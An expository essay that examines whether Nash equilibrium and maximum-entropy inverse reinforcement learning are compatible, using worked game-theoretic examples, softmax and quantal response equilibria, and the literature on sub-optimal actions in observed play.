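# Is Nash equilibrium compatible with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning? The dispute over sub-optimal actions

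## What do Nash equilibrium and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning each assume?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each situation and action to represent what the agent is trying to achieve. IRL suits tasks such as driving, which people perform easily but would struggle to write down as a formula. When several agents share an environment, how well one does depends on what the others do, so an observer inferring each agent's reward has to assume something about how their behaviours fit together. The most common assumption, taken from game theory, is Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could do better by changing its own behaviour alone. Maximum-entropy IRL, a leading form of IRL, instead assumes that every action has some probability, even a poor one, and that better actions are more probable.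 Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether an observer can hold both assumptions at once.

### Markov games and their equilibria

The usual setting is the Markov game. *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Littman, 1994) brought it into the study of learning agents. Earlier work had a single learner and treated all other agents as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. A Markov game has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a distribution over starting states and a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less. At each step, all the agents act at the same time, and their actions form a joint action a. Agent i receives a reward rᵢ(s, a) that depends on the state s and the joint action a, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that also depends on s and a.

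A policy πᵢ(aᵢ | s) is the probability that agent i takes action aᵢ in state s. An agent's expected return is the discounted sum of rewards that it can expect when all the agents follow their policies, written together as π:

Vᵢ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) | π ]

The simplest Markov game has one state and lasts one step, so the return is just a payoff. One such game, which we call the defection game, is enough to test most of the claims in this dispute. Two agents, A and B, each choose to cooperate or defect. The table gives A's payoff first, then B's.

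| | B cooperates | B defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives a payoff of 3 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, while cooperating gives 2 and 0. So defecting gives exactly 1 more whatever the other agent does, even if it chooses at random.

A best response is a policy that earns the highest expected return against fixed policies of the others, written π₋ᵢ:

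πᵢ is a best response if Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = max over πᵢ′ of Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ)

An action is sub-optimal if its expected return, given how the others play, is below the best available. In the defection game, cooperating is always sub-optimal, with an expected return 1 below the best.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of independent policies, each of which is a best response to the others. "Independent" means that the agents randomise separately, with no shared signal to coordinate them. In symbols, for every agent i and every alternative policy πᵢ′:

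Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ)

The defection game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, in which both agents defect. Other games can have several equilibria, and an agent's return can differ between them, whereas all optimal policies for a single agent acting alone have the same return.

An epsilon-Nash equilibrium relaxes the condition by a fixed amount ε, measured in the same units as the reward. No agent can gain more than ε by deviating alone:

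Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − ε

In the defection game, each agent would gain exactly 1 by switching away from mutual cooperation, so mutual cooperation is an epsilon-Nash equilibrium for ε = 1 but not for any smaller ε. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) expresses the same idea as a single number, the largest gain any agent could get by deviating. This number is zero at a Nash equilibrium and positive everywhere else, and a set of policies is an epsilon-Nash equilibrium when the number is at most ε.

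Definitions of Nash equilibrium differ on where the Nash inequality must hold, which can matter in longer games. Freihaut and Ramponi require it to hold from every state. Song, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, first state it informally for returns averaged over the starting states. Agents who would play badly in a situation that never arises meet the averaged condition but not the every-state one.

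### From behaviour to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers rewards from behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) assume the behaviour is optimal and look for rewards that would make it so. Far too many rewards meet this condition. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, because all policies then earn the same total reward. In a game, zero rewards make every set of policies a Nash equilibrium. An observer who requires only that a reward be consistent with the behaviour may therefore find one that contains no information.

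Real demonstrations also bring the opposite problem. A demonstrator is an agent whose behaviour the observer records, and many papers call it an "expert" even when it isn't one. If a demonstrator sometimes does one thing and sometimes another, for no reason the observer can see, a trivial reward may be the only one that makes all of its behaviour optimal.

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) deals with both problems. It describes each path through the environment by its features, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns, and looks for a probability distribution over paths whose average features match the demonstrator's. Many distributions meet this condition, so the method uses the one with the highest entropy, the standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. In an environment without chance events, that distribution gives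 each path a probability proportional to exp(reward), where the reward is a weighted sum of the path's features. The weights are the multipliers on the matching constraints, and they define the inferred reward.

That recipe needs a repair when the environment is itself random. The entropy of whole paths counts the randomness of the surroundings along with the randomness of the agent's choices, so maximising it favours actions with uncertain outcomes, as Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, replaced it with causal entropy, which counts only the agent's own choices, each conditioned on what the agent could know when it made the choice. With discounting, and for policies that depend only on the current state, the formula is:

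H(π) = E[ −Σₜ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ) | π ]

In a game, the other agents are another source of randomness, so causal entropy is the version of entropy that applies. The 2010 paper applied it to agents who take turns on a grid, and noted that learning one agent's policy is a single-agent problem when the others' policies are known. Those policies usually aren't known, so the paper used a method that updates one agent at a time, with no guarantee of reaching the best solution.

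Later work on games mostly writes the method as an objective for the reward. Let πᴱ stand for the demonstrators' policies, let Hᵢ be agent i's causal entropy while the other demonstrators behave as observed, and let τ, the temperature, be the weight on entropy. Maximum-entropy IRL picks the reward rᵢ that maximises

Vᵢ(πᴱ) − max over πᵢ of [ Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢᴱ) + τ Hᵢ(πᵢ) ]

The first term is the demonstrator's return under the candidate reward. The second is the highest total of return and entropy that any policy could have achieved in the demonstrator's place. Song and colleagues sum such terms over the agents and subtract a penalty on the reward function to narrow the choice of reward further.

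Adding the demonstrator's entropy term, τ Hᵢ(πᵢᴱ), to this expression doesn't change which reward maximizes it, because the term doesn't depend on the reward. The expression then equals minus the demonstrator's shortfall, which is how far the demonstrator falls below the best policy when return and entropy both count. The method therefore looks for a reward that brings this shortfall as close to zero as possible. Nash equilibrium requires the shortfall to be zero when only return counts. For one agent facing fixed opponents, the two assumptions differ only by the entropy term.

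### The softmax policy

A single decision is enough to work out what that term does to behaviour. Suppose an agent chooses among a few actions, and action a brings expected return Q(a) given how the others play. The agent picks probabilities p(a) to maximise expected return plus τ times entropy:

Σ p(a) Q(a) − τ Σ p(a) log p(a), subject to Σ p(a) = 1

Attach a multiplier μ to the constraint and set the derivative with respect to each p(a) to zero:

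Q(a) − τ log p(a) − τ − μ = 0

So log p(a) equals Q(a)/τ plus a constant that is the same for every action. Choosing the constant so that the probabilities add up to 1 gives the softmax policy:

p(a) = exp(Q(a)/τ) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(Q(b)/τ), summed over all actions b

The objective is strictly concave, so this is its only maximum. To get the value there, substitute log p(a) = Q(a)/τ − log Z into the objective. The two terms in Q cancel and what remains is τ log Z, or

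τ log Σ exp(Q(a)/τ)

This is a softened maximum. It is never below the highest Q(a), and it approaches the highest Q(a) as τ shrinks to zero. (Ziebart and his co-authors use the word "softmax" for this quantity, in 2010, and not for the policy.)

In the defection game, suppose the other agent cooperates with probability q. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 2q, and defecting has an expected payoff of 2q + 1. The 2q cancels in the ratio of the two choice probabilities, so the probability of defecting is 1 / (1 + exp(−1/τ)), where τ is the temperature. This is about 73% at τ = 1 and about 98% at τ = 0.25, and it falls towards 50% as τ grows. It never reaches 100% at any positive temperature, which is the source of the dispute over compatibility with Nash equilibrium. Only the ratio of payoff to temperature matters, so doubling both τ and every payoff leaves the behaviour unchanged.

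The same result holds over many steps, but Q(a) then includes future entropy as well as rewards. This is because Ziebart and colleagues (2010) compute Q backwards from the last step, passing back the softened maximum at each step. Replacing the softened maximum with an ordinary one gives the textbook algorithm for finding an optimal policy. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) likewise notes that the softened value is both the constant that normalises the policy and the best achievable total of return and entropy.

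With the derivation in hand, it is easy to check that the zero reward has lost its privilege. For one decision the IRL objective becomes

Σ pᴱ(a) r(a) − τ log Σ exp(r(a)/τ)

where pᴱ(a) is how often the demonstrator chose a, and r(a) is the payoff to be inferred, averaged over what the other agent does. The slope with respect to r(a) is pᴱ(a) minus the softmax probability of a. At the maximum, then, the softmax policy reproduces the demonstrator's frequencies. Take τ = 1 and an agent who defects 73% of the time. The all-zero reward scores −log 2, about −0.69. A reward that makes defecting worth 1 more than cooperating scores about −0.58, and no reward does better. Zero would win only if the agent had split its choices evenly.

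Some ambiguity remains in the inferred payoffs, because adding the same constant to both doesn't change the predicted action probabilities. If the agent always defects, as the Nash equilibrium of this game requires, the score keeps rising as the inferred gap between the two payoffs grows, so no finite reward attains the maximum. The 2010 derivation excludes this case by assuming that the modelled distribution gives every action some probability, though it notes that small changes, such as letting the averages match only approximately, would cover the other cases.

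### Prediction or mistakes

The derivation assumed that the agent maximises return plus entropy but didn't justify this assumption. The literature offers two justifications, which are easy to confuse.

On the first interpretation, the softmax is an observer's statistical prediction of the demonstrator's behaviour. The observer knows a few averages about the demonstrator and wants to assume nothing more, so the observer uses what Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, following the physicist E. T. Jaynes, call "the least committed" distribution. They prove that, among all predictions made from the same averages, it has the smallest worst-case log-loss, a standard penalty for giving low probability to what then happens. The randomness reflects the observer's ignorance, and the demonstrator may not be randomising at all.

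On the second reading, the softmax describes the agents. They try to take the best action but sometimes make mistakes, and they make a mistake less often the more return it would lose them. Gleave and Toyer introduce the entropy bonus as a way to model sub-optimal actions as "random mistakes", which they think is important for modelling people. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) similarly describes agents in games as playing "noisy best responses", and adds that this often fits data on human behaviour better than Nash equilibrium does. One can also suppose that the agents value randomness for its own sake. Their actions are then not mistakes by their own standards, though some are still sub-optimal when measured by return alone.

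Both readings go back to the founding papers. Ziebart and colleagues tested how well the 2008 method predicted routes, using GPS records of 25 taxi drivers covering over 100,000 miles around Pittsburgh. Its most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route driven, against 77.7% for the best rival. The model used a single set of reward weights for all the drivers, so some of its randomness presumably represented differences between drivers and between trips rather than errors. In the 2010 paper, the demonstrator did make errors. Ziebart and colleagues added noise to the actions of an optimal controller for a simulated helicopter and recorded five flights. A rival method that looked for a cost function under which those flights were optimal performed poorly because no such function existed, while the controller from the maximum-entropy method did at least as well as the demonstrations.

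Whether a softmax policy describes each agent or only an observer's predictions affects whether the agents can be in Nash equilibrium. Suppose an observer records 100 agents in the defection game and sees 27 of them cooperate. A softmax policy at τ = 1 fits these data almost perfectly. If it describes each agent, then each cooperates about a quarter of the time, giving up 1 each time, and the agents are not in Nash equilibrium. But the same record could come from 73 agents who always defect and 27 who care about the other player and always cooperate, with every agent playing a best response under its own reward. In that case, the softmax policy would predict the next agent's action just as well, but it would be wrong about what any individual agent wants.

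So a softmax fit doesn't by itself show that agents depart from equilibrium. On the prediction reading, equilibrium is something an observer may or may not know about the agents. *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, 2010) allows for this by letting the observer impose game-theoretic rationality as a constraint before maximising entropy. On the mistakes reading, equilibrium and the softmax model do conflict, to a degree that depends on τ. Part of the dispute comes from authors who assume one reading and respond to authors who assume the other.

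Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wrote that Nash equilibrium is incompatible with maximum-entropy reinforcement learning because it "assumes the agents never take sub-optimal actions". Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning is the forward problem inside the inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) objective. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Agent Interactions Modeling with Correlated Policies*, took this as a claim about maximum-entropy IRL and replied that the method is equivalent to finding an epsilon-Nash equilibrium when the other demonstrators' policies are given. Epsilon-Nash equilibrium is weaker than Nash equilibrium and allows some sub-optimal actions, so the two statements could both be true.

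## Does a Nash equilibrium really rule out sub-optimal actions?

For games with a single decision, Yu and colleagues are right that agents in a Nash equilibrium never take sub-optimal actions. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, proved in a few lines that this property is equivalent to the definition of equilibrium.

Fix the other agents' policies, let Q(a) be the expected payoff of action a against them, and let M be the highest of these payoffs. An agent who plays each action with probability p(a) earns the weighted average Σ p(a) Q(a), which falls short of M by

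M − Σ p(a) Q(a) = Σ p(a) [M − Q(a)]

No term on the right is negative, so the shortfall is zero only if p(a) = 0 for every action with Q(a) below M. A best response therefore gives positive probability only to actions that are best responses themselves. This is called the support condition, because the support of a policy is the set of actions it gives positive probability. So no equilibrium uses an action that does worse than some alternative whatever the other players do. Such an action is called dominated, and cooperating in the defection game is an example.

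The condition still allows random play. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The Matcher wins 1 from the Mismatcher if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players show heads with probability 1/2. Heads and tails then both earn 0 on average, so neither action is sub-optimal.

If the Matcher's prize for matching on heads rises from 1 to 3 and the Mismatcher's payoffs stay the same, the Matcher still shows heads exactly half the time in the new equilibrium, because only that mix keeps the Mismatcher indifferent. The Mismatcher shows heads a third of the time, which keeps the Matcher indifferent. If both players instead make softmax responses to each other at τ = 1, the Matcher shows heads about 60% of the time and the Mismatcher about 40%. Tails then earns the Matcher about 0.4 less than heads, but the Matcher still plays it about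 40% of the time. The softmax model therefore requires some play of worse actions, whereas Nash equilibrium permits randomising only among equally good ones.

Laboratory subjects resemble the softmax players in at least one respect. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) report in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* that subjects often change their behavior a lot when payoffs change in ways that don't affect the Nash prediction.

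### States that play never reaches

Taken literally, the claim that a Nash equilibrium rules out sub-optimal actions has an exception in games with several states. Suppose A first decides whether to stay out or enter. If A stays out, the game ends with A getting 1 and B getting 3. If A enters, B chooses between sharing, which gives each of them 2, and fighting, which gives each of them 0.

Suppose A stays out and B's policy is to fight. A would get 0 by entering, so staying out is a best response. B never has to act, so B gets 3 under any policy. These policies form a Nash equilibrium when each agent's return is measured from the start of the game, but B's policy is sub-optimal by 2 in the second state. A definition that requires a best response from every state, like Freihaut and Ramponi's, excludes this equilibrium. Under that definition, B must share, so A enters.

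The exception for states that play never reaches does little to explain a mistake in the data. If play reaches a state with positive probability and an agent sometimes takes a sub-optimal action there, the agent could raise its return from the initial state by switching to a better action. So the support condition holds in every state the demonstrators visit, and those are the only states where their actions can appear in the data. Under softmax policies the exception disappears, because every action has positive probability and so does reaching any state that some sequence of actions could reach.

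### When the two models coincide

A set of policies is a softmax equilibrium if each agent plays a softmax response to the others (economists call this a logit quantal response equilibrium). The support condition implies that a softmax equilibrium of a one-shot game at a positive temperature is also an exact Nash equilibrium of the same game only if everyone plays uniformly at random.

Softmax policies can form a Nash equilibrium only if every agent plays uniformly at random. A softmax policy gives every action positive probability, so in a Nash equilibrium the support condition requires all of an agent's actions to have the same expected payoff against the other agents' policies. A softmax over equal payoffs gives every action the same probability.

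Conversely, if uniform play by everyone is a Nash equilibrium, then all actions earn the same against it, and the softmax response to it is uniform at any temperature. Uniform play is a Nash equilibrium in ordinary matching pennies. It is not one in the version with the prize of 3, even though that game's Nash equilibrium gives every action positive probability, because heads earns the Matcher more than tails against an opponent who plays uniformly. Uniform play is an equilibrium only if the payoffs happen to make all actions earn the same against it, and a small change to one payoff can break that equality.

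Only a weaker statement holds for longer games, because a maximum-entropy agent also values randomness in its future actions. Suppose an agent picks one of two doors, with one action available behind the left door and two behind the right, and all rewards are zero. Without discounting, the maximum-entropy policy picks the right door two-thirds of the time, because more entropy is available there. This policy isn't uniform over the doors, but it is optimal for return because every policy earns zero. The requirement that remains in longer games is that all of an agent's actions have the same expected return in every state the agents can reach, so none of those actions is sub-optimal.

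### One dominated action in the data

Exact Nash equilibrium creates a practical problem for an observer who compares candidate rewards by likelihood, the probability that a model gives to the whole record of observed actions. In the defection game with its original payoffs, the equilibrium gives cooperating a probability of zero, so a single cooperative choice makes the likelihood of the whole record zero, even if the other 99 choices are defections. The observer can't distinguish a nearly correct reward from a badly wrong one when both give the record a likelihood of zero.

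Suppose that one player cooperates 12 times in 100, and the observer wants to infer g, the payoff from defecting minus the payoff from cooperating, averaged over what the other player does. Under exact Nash equilibrium:

- If g is positive, the player never cooperates, and the 12 cooperative choices have probability zero.
- If g is negative, the player never defects, and the 88 defections have probability zero.
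- If g is zero, the player is indifferent, and any mixture is a best response, including 12 to 88.

Only g = 0 survives. The observer would reach the same answer from 1 cooperative choice or from 99, so the frequency has told them nothing about the payoffs. The softmax model uses the frequency. It sets 1 / (1 + exp(−g/τ)) equal to 0.88, which gives

g = τ ln(88/12) ≈ 1.99 τ

The player prefers defecting by about two temperatures. (The data don't fix τ itself.)

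The indifferent Nash player and the softmax player fit the observed behaviour equally well, since both can cooperate with probability 0.12, but they would respond differently if the payoffs changed. If cooperating earned a bonus of half the softmax temperature, the indifferent player should cooperate every time, while the softmax player's rate should rise from 12% to about 18%. This difference matters to an observer who wants the reward in order to predict behaviour in a new situation.

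The problem is common in real data. In *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013) pooled ten sets of experiments, with 142 two-player games and 13,863 choices. In 82% of the games, every Nash equilibrium gave probability zero to some action that at least one subject took. They add that an epsilon-equilibrium wouldn't by itself solve the problem, because it can also give an action probability zero. *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (2025) cites other laboratory evidence against exact equilibrium, from experiments going back to 1960 in which play departed systematically from standard theory.

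Yu and colleagues concluded from the support condition that methods based on Nash equilibrium "might lack the ability to handle irrational (or computationally bounded) experts". They were right to say "might", because an observer can keep Nash equilibrium and account for the mistakes in another way.

### Noise outside the equilibrium

Sub-optimal actions could be errors in execution, where agents choose equilibrium actions but sometimes do something they didn't intend. Wright and Leyton-Brown built the simplest model of this kind, which they call Nash equilibrium with error. Each player picks an action uniformly at random with probability δ and otherwise plays the equilibrium. To fit the player who cooperates 12 times in 100, δ/2 must equal 0.12, so δ is 24%.

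This removes the zero, and the inferred gap no longer has to be zero. But the likelihood is now the same for every positive g. The player would slip equally often whether defecting was worth a penny more than cooperating or a million pounds more. The softmax model can estimate the size of the gap only because it assumes that players make a mistake less often when they lose more by it.

Uniform slips also predicted people's behaviour badly. In Wright and Leyton-Brown's comparison, Nash equilibrium with error did worse than all five behavioural models on all but two of the individual datasets. This is only weak evidence for a softmax equilibrium, because the most accurate of the five models combined payoff-sensitive errors with a limit on how many steps people reason about one another. On the pooled data, the softmax equilibrium did worse than models with limited reasoning and no payoff-sensitive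 errors.

*Maximum-Entropy Multi-Agent Dynamic Games* (Mehr, Wang and Schwager, 2021) also mentions people's unintended actions, noisy information and limited computation as reasons to replace exact Nash equilibrium with a softmax version. Unintended actions alone don't lead to a softmax, which makes worse actions less likely. A driver's hand doesn't necessarily slip less often when a slip would be more dangerous.

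Slips can also change what the other players should do. A model that computes the equilibrium first and adds noise afterwards misses this effect. The omission makes no difference in the defection game, where defecting is best whatever the other player does, but it can matter a great deal in other games. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a claim and both receive the lower one, with an additional transfer from the higher claimant to the lower. Goeree and colleagues note that for some payoffs the Nash equilibrium is at the bottom of the range of claims, while the softmax equilibrium puts almost all its probability at the top.

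Measurement error may also be the cause, if the agents played the equilibrium but the observer recorded it inaccurately. *Inferring Objectives in Continuous Dynamic Games from Noise-Corrupted Partial State Observations* (2021) considers an observer who sees only part of each agent's state, through a noisy sensor. It keeps Nash equilibrium as a constraint on the true paths and looks for the objectives and paths that make the sensor readings most likely. Any reading the sensor could have produced has positive likelihood, so the method tolerates readings that depart slightly from the equilibrium path. A follow-up, *Online and Offline Learning of Player Objectives from Partial Observations* (2023), reports that estimating the paths together with the objectives makes the method less sensitive to observation noise.

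This assumes that the observer knows how the sensor errs and that the agents never err. That may be reasonable for a car's position measured to within half a metre. For the defection game, it would mean that 12 of the 100 entries were misread, which is hard to believe when each entry records a choice between two buttons.

*Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (Reinhard Selten, 1975) introduced the trembling hand to deal with implausible behaviour in parts of a game that play doesn't reach. The method gives every action at least some tiny probability, finds an equilibrium under that restriction, and then shrinks the tiny probabilities to zero. A Nash equilibrium that is the limit of such a sequence is called perfect. In the entry game, A now enters by accident once in a while, so a policy of fighting lowers B's expected payoff, and only the equilibrium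 in which A enters and B shares survives. Trembling hands don't explain observed mistakes, because the trembles vanish in the limit. Every perfect equilibrium is still a Nash equilibrium, and cooperation in the defection game still has probability zero.

John Harsanyi's 1973 approach comes closest to reconciling the two sides. It adds a small shock, hidden from the other players, to each player's payoff from each action. Each player takes the best action given their own shocks, so their choices look random only to others. Harsanyi showed that as the shocks shrink to zero, this behaviour approaches an equilibrium of the original game. Game theorists call the approach purification because it turns random policies into deterministic ones.

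If the shocks don't shrink, the choice probabilities can be exactly a softmax. This happens when each action gets an independent shock from the extreme-value distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, with scale τ. The player cooperates when the shock to cooperating exceeds the shock to defecting by more than g, which has probability 1 / (1 + exp(g/τ)). At g = 1.99 τ this is 12%, as before. On the 12 occasions when the player cooperated, the shocks had made cooperating the better action.

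This behaviour is an exact Bayesian Nash equilibrium of the game that includes the shocks, meaning that each player's policy is a best response given what that player knows. According to *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007), this requires that the players' shocks be private and independent of one another, and that everyone know the average payoffs and the distribution of the shocks. That equilibrium doesn't contradict the coincidence result, which concerns a single game with a single set of payoffs. The softmax policies are a Nash equilibrium of the game with shocks but, except in the uniform case, not of the game without them.

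Whether the 12 cooperative choices were mistakes then depends on what the shocks are. Haile and colleagues mention two interpretations. A shock could be an error in calculating what an action is worth, in which case the player gave up 1.99 τ each time by cooperating. It could also be a real part of the player's payoff that the observer's model leaves out, and then cooperating involved no loss.

Shocks are also risky to use because they can fit almost any behaviour. Haile and colleagues prove that, for any one-shot game and any behaviour in which every action has positive probability, some set of shocks averaging zero reproduces that behaviour, even if the shocks must be independent across actions. Goeree and colleagues give an example with two actions worth 1 and 2. Suppose the shock to the worse action is +2 with probability p and −2p/(1 − p) otherwise, and the better action has no shock.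 The average shock is zero, but the player takes the worse action with probability p, which can be arbitrarily close to 1.

So the inferred gap in the defection game depends on the assumed shocks as well as on the 12 cooperative choices. Changing only the shape of the curve makes little difference. The gap is 1.17 standard deviations of the difference between the two shocks if the shocks are normal, and 1.10 if they are extreme-value. But if the shocks to cooperating and defecting can have different distributions, the same record is consistent with a gap of any size, including a negative one.

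## Which equilibrium do entropy-maximising agents reach?

When every agent maximises expected return plus τ times the entropy of its own policy, any equilibrium they reach is a logit quantal response equilibrium (QRE), also called a softmax equilibrium. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) introduced QRE for one-shot games as a statistical version of Nash equilibrium.

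Let Qᵢ(a) be agent i's expected payoff from action a. Against fixed opponents, exactly one policy maximises return plus entropy, the softmax over these payoffs. But the opponents aren't fixed. They are solving the same problem, and their policies p₋ᵢ determine Qᵢ. So the softmax condition has to hold for all the agents at once:

pᵢ(a) = exp(Qᵢ(a; p₋ᵢ)/τ) / Σ exp(Qᵢ(b; p₋ᵢ)/τ), for every agent i and every action a

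A set of policies that meets this condition is a fixed point, meaning that putting the policies into the right-hand side gives the same policies back. A game with finitely many actions always has at least one, because the right-hand side is a continuous map from sets of policies to sets of policies, and Brouwer's theorem guarantees that such a map has a fixed point.

### The game with entropy added

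If the payoffs are changed so that agent i receives Vᵢ(p) + τH(pᵢ), its ordinary expected payoff plus τ times the entropy of its own policy, then the softmax is its only best response. A set of policies is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the new game exactly when it is a logit QRE of the original game. Mehr and colleagues state the same equivalence for games with many steps.

When entropy is added to the reward, a best response can include actions that earn less than others. The usual rule that a best response uses only the best actions is proved by assuming that a policy earns the weighted average of what its actions earn, and entropy isn't an average of that kind. With entropy added, an action is in effect worth Q(a) − τ log p(a), so its bonus is larger the less often it is used. In the defection game at τ = 1, an agent cooperates about 27% of the time. Cooperating earns 1 less than defecting,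 but its bonus is 1.31 against 0.31, so the two actions are worth the same and the agent has no reason to shift probability from one to the other.

Whether Nash equilibrium is incompatible with maximum entropy depends on which payoffs are used. Under the original payoffs, Yu and colleagues are right that the two are incompatible in one-shot games, except when everyone plays uniformly at random. Under the payoffs with entropy added, maximum-entropy agents are in exact Nash equilibrium by construction. The IRL objective uses these entropy-added payoffs, and the shortfall it measures is zero for every demonstrator exactly when their policies form a QRE under the candidate reward.

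Any behaviour is a Nash equilibrium under some payoffs (zero payoffs will do), but the added entropy term has the same form in every game and only one free parameter, so I don't think this reconciliation is entirely trivial. It still matters whether the agents are playing the game with entropy added, and an observer who uses the softmax only to make cautious predictions has no reason to believe that they are.

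### What happens as the temperature falls

In the defection game, the equilibrium is easy to compute because defecting earns exactly 1 more whatever the other agent does.

| τ | Probability of cooperating | Expected payoff to each agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.269 | 1.269 |
| 0.5 | 0.119 | 1.119 |
| 0.1 | 0.000045 | 1.000045 |

Both agents earn more than the 1 they would get in the Nash equilibrium because both sometimes cooperate. Each cooperative choice lowers that agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other agent's by 2.

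The probability of cooperating vanishes as τ goes to zero. More generally, McKelvey and Palfrey show that the limits of logit equilibria as τ goes to zero are Nash equilibria. Suppose action a is worse than the best action by some margin m > 0 in the limit. For small τ the margin is at least m/2, so the probability of a is at most exp(−m/(2τ)), which goes to zero. Only best responses keep positive probability in the limit, so the limit is a Nash equilibrium.

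Not every Nash equilibrium is the limit of quantal response equilibria (QREs) as the temperature τ falls to zero. Suppose two agents each choose A or B, and both get 1 if both choose A and 0 otherwise. Both choosing B is a Nash equilibrium, since neither gains by switching alone. But in a QRE each agent plays A with some probability, which makes A the better choice for the other, so each plays A more than half the time at every temperature. As τ falls to zero, the probability that each plays A approaches 1.

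McKelvey and Palfrey also use the temperature τ to choose among Nash equilibria. At a very high temperature there is only one QRE, and it is close to uniform play. In almost all games, a continuous path of QREs leads from this equilibrium to a single Nash equilibrium as τ falls to zero.

### One equilibrium or several

A QRE need not be unique. Suppose two agents each choose left or right, and both get 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. If the other agent plays left with probability q, left is worth q and right is worth 1 − q. The equilibrium condition is

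p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2q − 1)/τ))

and the same with p and q exchanged. Both agents must play left with the same probability, because each one's response rises with the other's.

At τ = 1 the only solution is p = 0.5. At τ = 0.25 there are three, with p near 0.98, 0.5 and 0.02. The two extra solutions appear when τ falls below 0.5. Near p = 0.5, a small change in one agent's probability changes the other's response by 1/(2τ) times as much, so below τ = 0.5, if one agent favours left slightly, the other responds by favouring it more strongly.

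For the same reason, the middle equilibrium at τ = 0.25 is unstable if agents adjust by responding to each other. The agents will probably end up at 0.98 or 0.02, and nothing in the payoffs or the temperature determines which. This game is one of the exceptions to McKelvey and Palfrey's selection. As the temperature falls from high values, the path stays at 0.5 and ends at the Nash equilibrium in which the agents match only half the time. If the payoff for matching on left were 1.1, the path would bend towards left.

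The same calculation gives a sufficient condition for a symmetric game with two agents and two actions to have only one equilibrium. Let k be how much the payoff difference between the actions changes as the other agent's probability of choosing the first action goes from 0 to 1. The slope of the softmax response is at most k/(4τ), so if k is less than 4τ, each response is smaller than the change that caused it and the equilibrium is unique. In the coordination game k is 2, which gives the threshold of τ = 0.5. In the defection game k is 0, so the equilibrium is unique at every positive temperature.

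A game with a single Nash equilibrium can have several QREs. *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria* (2023) identifies several logit equilibria in versions of the prisoner's dilemma, the family of games that includes the defection game. In one such case, mutual cooperation gives each agent 2 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 12 and a lone cooperator gets 0.9. Defecting always yields more, but by 10 against a cooperator and only 0.1 against a defector. At τ = 1 there is an equilibrium in which both agents cooperate about 16% of the time, and there are two lopsided ones in which one agent cooperates about 45% of the time and the other about 1%. The agent that cooperates more in the lopsided equilibria faces an almost certain defector, so cooperating barely lowers its expected payoff.

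Two-player zero-sum games, such as ordinary matching pennies, are safe at any positive temperature. Let U be the first player's expected payoff, so that the second player's is −U, and consider

L = U + τH(p) − τH(q)

The first player's policy p maximises L, and the second player's policy q minimises it, because each player's own entropy is the only entropy term that player can affect. L is strictly concave in p and strictly convex in q, so there is exactly one pair of policies, the QRE, at which neither player can do better by changing only their own policy.

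### Games with several moves

McKelvey and Palfrey extended quantal response equilibrium to sequential games in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998). Their version treats each decision point as if a separate agent made the choice. The calculation starts with the last mover, who plays a softmax over the final payoffs, and works backwards, finding the expected payoff of each earlier action given the random play that follows.

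As τ falls to zero, the QRE rules out threats that nobody would carry out, such as B's threat to fight in the entry game. At τ = 1, B fights only 12% of the time, so entering is worth about 1.76 to A, against 1 for staying out, and A enters 68% of the time. In the limit, B always shares and A always enters.

The 1998 version of this equilibrium differs from maximum-entropy IRL in that it counts the payoffs that follow an action but not the entropy of later choices. In the two-door example, the maximum-entropy agent picks the right door two-thirds of the time, while an agent following the 1998 definition picks each door half the time. The two definitions agree in one-shot games, but in longer games only an equilibrium that counts later entropy is a Nash equilibrium of the game with entropy added.

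Mehr and colleagues extend the softmax condition to continuous states and actions, such as a car's position and acceleration. In their entropic cost equilibrium, the probability density of an action is proportional to exp(−expected cost), and the agents randomise independently. Their definition includes only costs, but in their proof of equivalence they use a softened value, carried back from later steps, that also includes later entropy. The proof works if the definition is read as including that entropy too. If the definition is read literally, its equilibrium can differ from the one in the proof, for the same reason as in the doors example.

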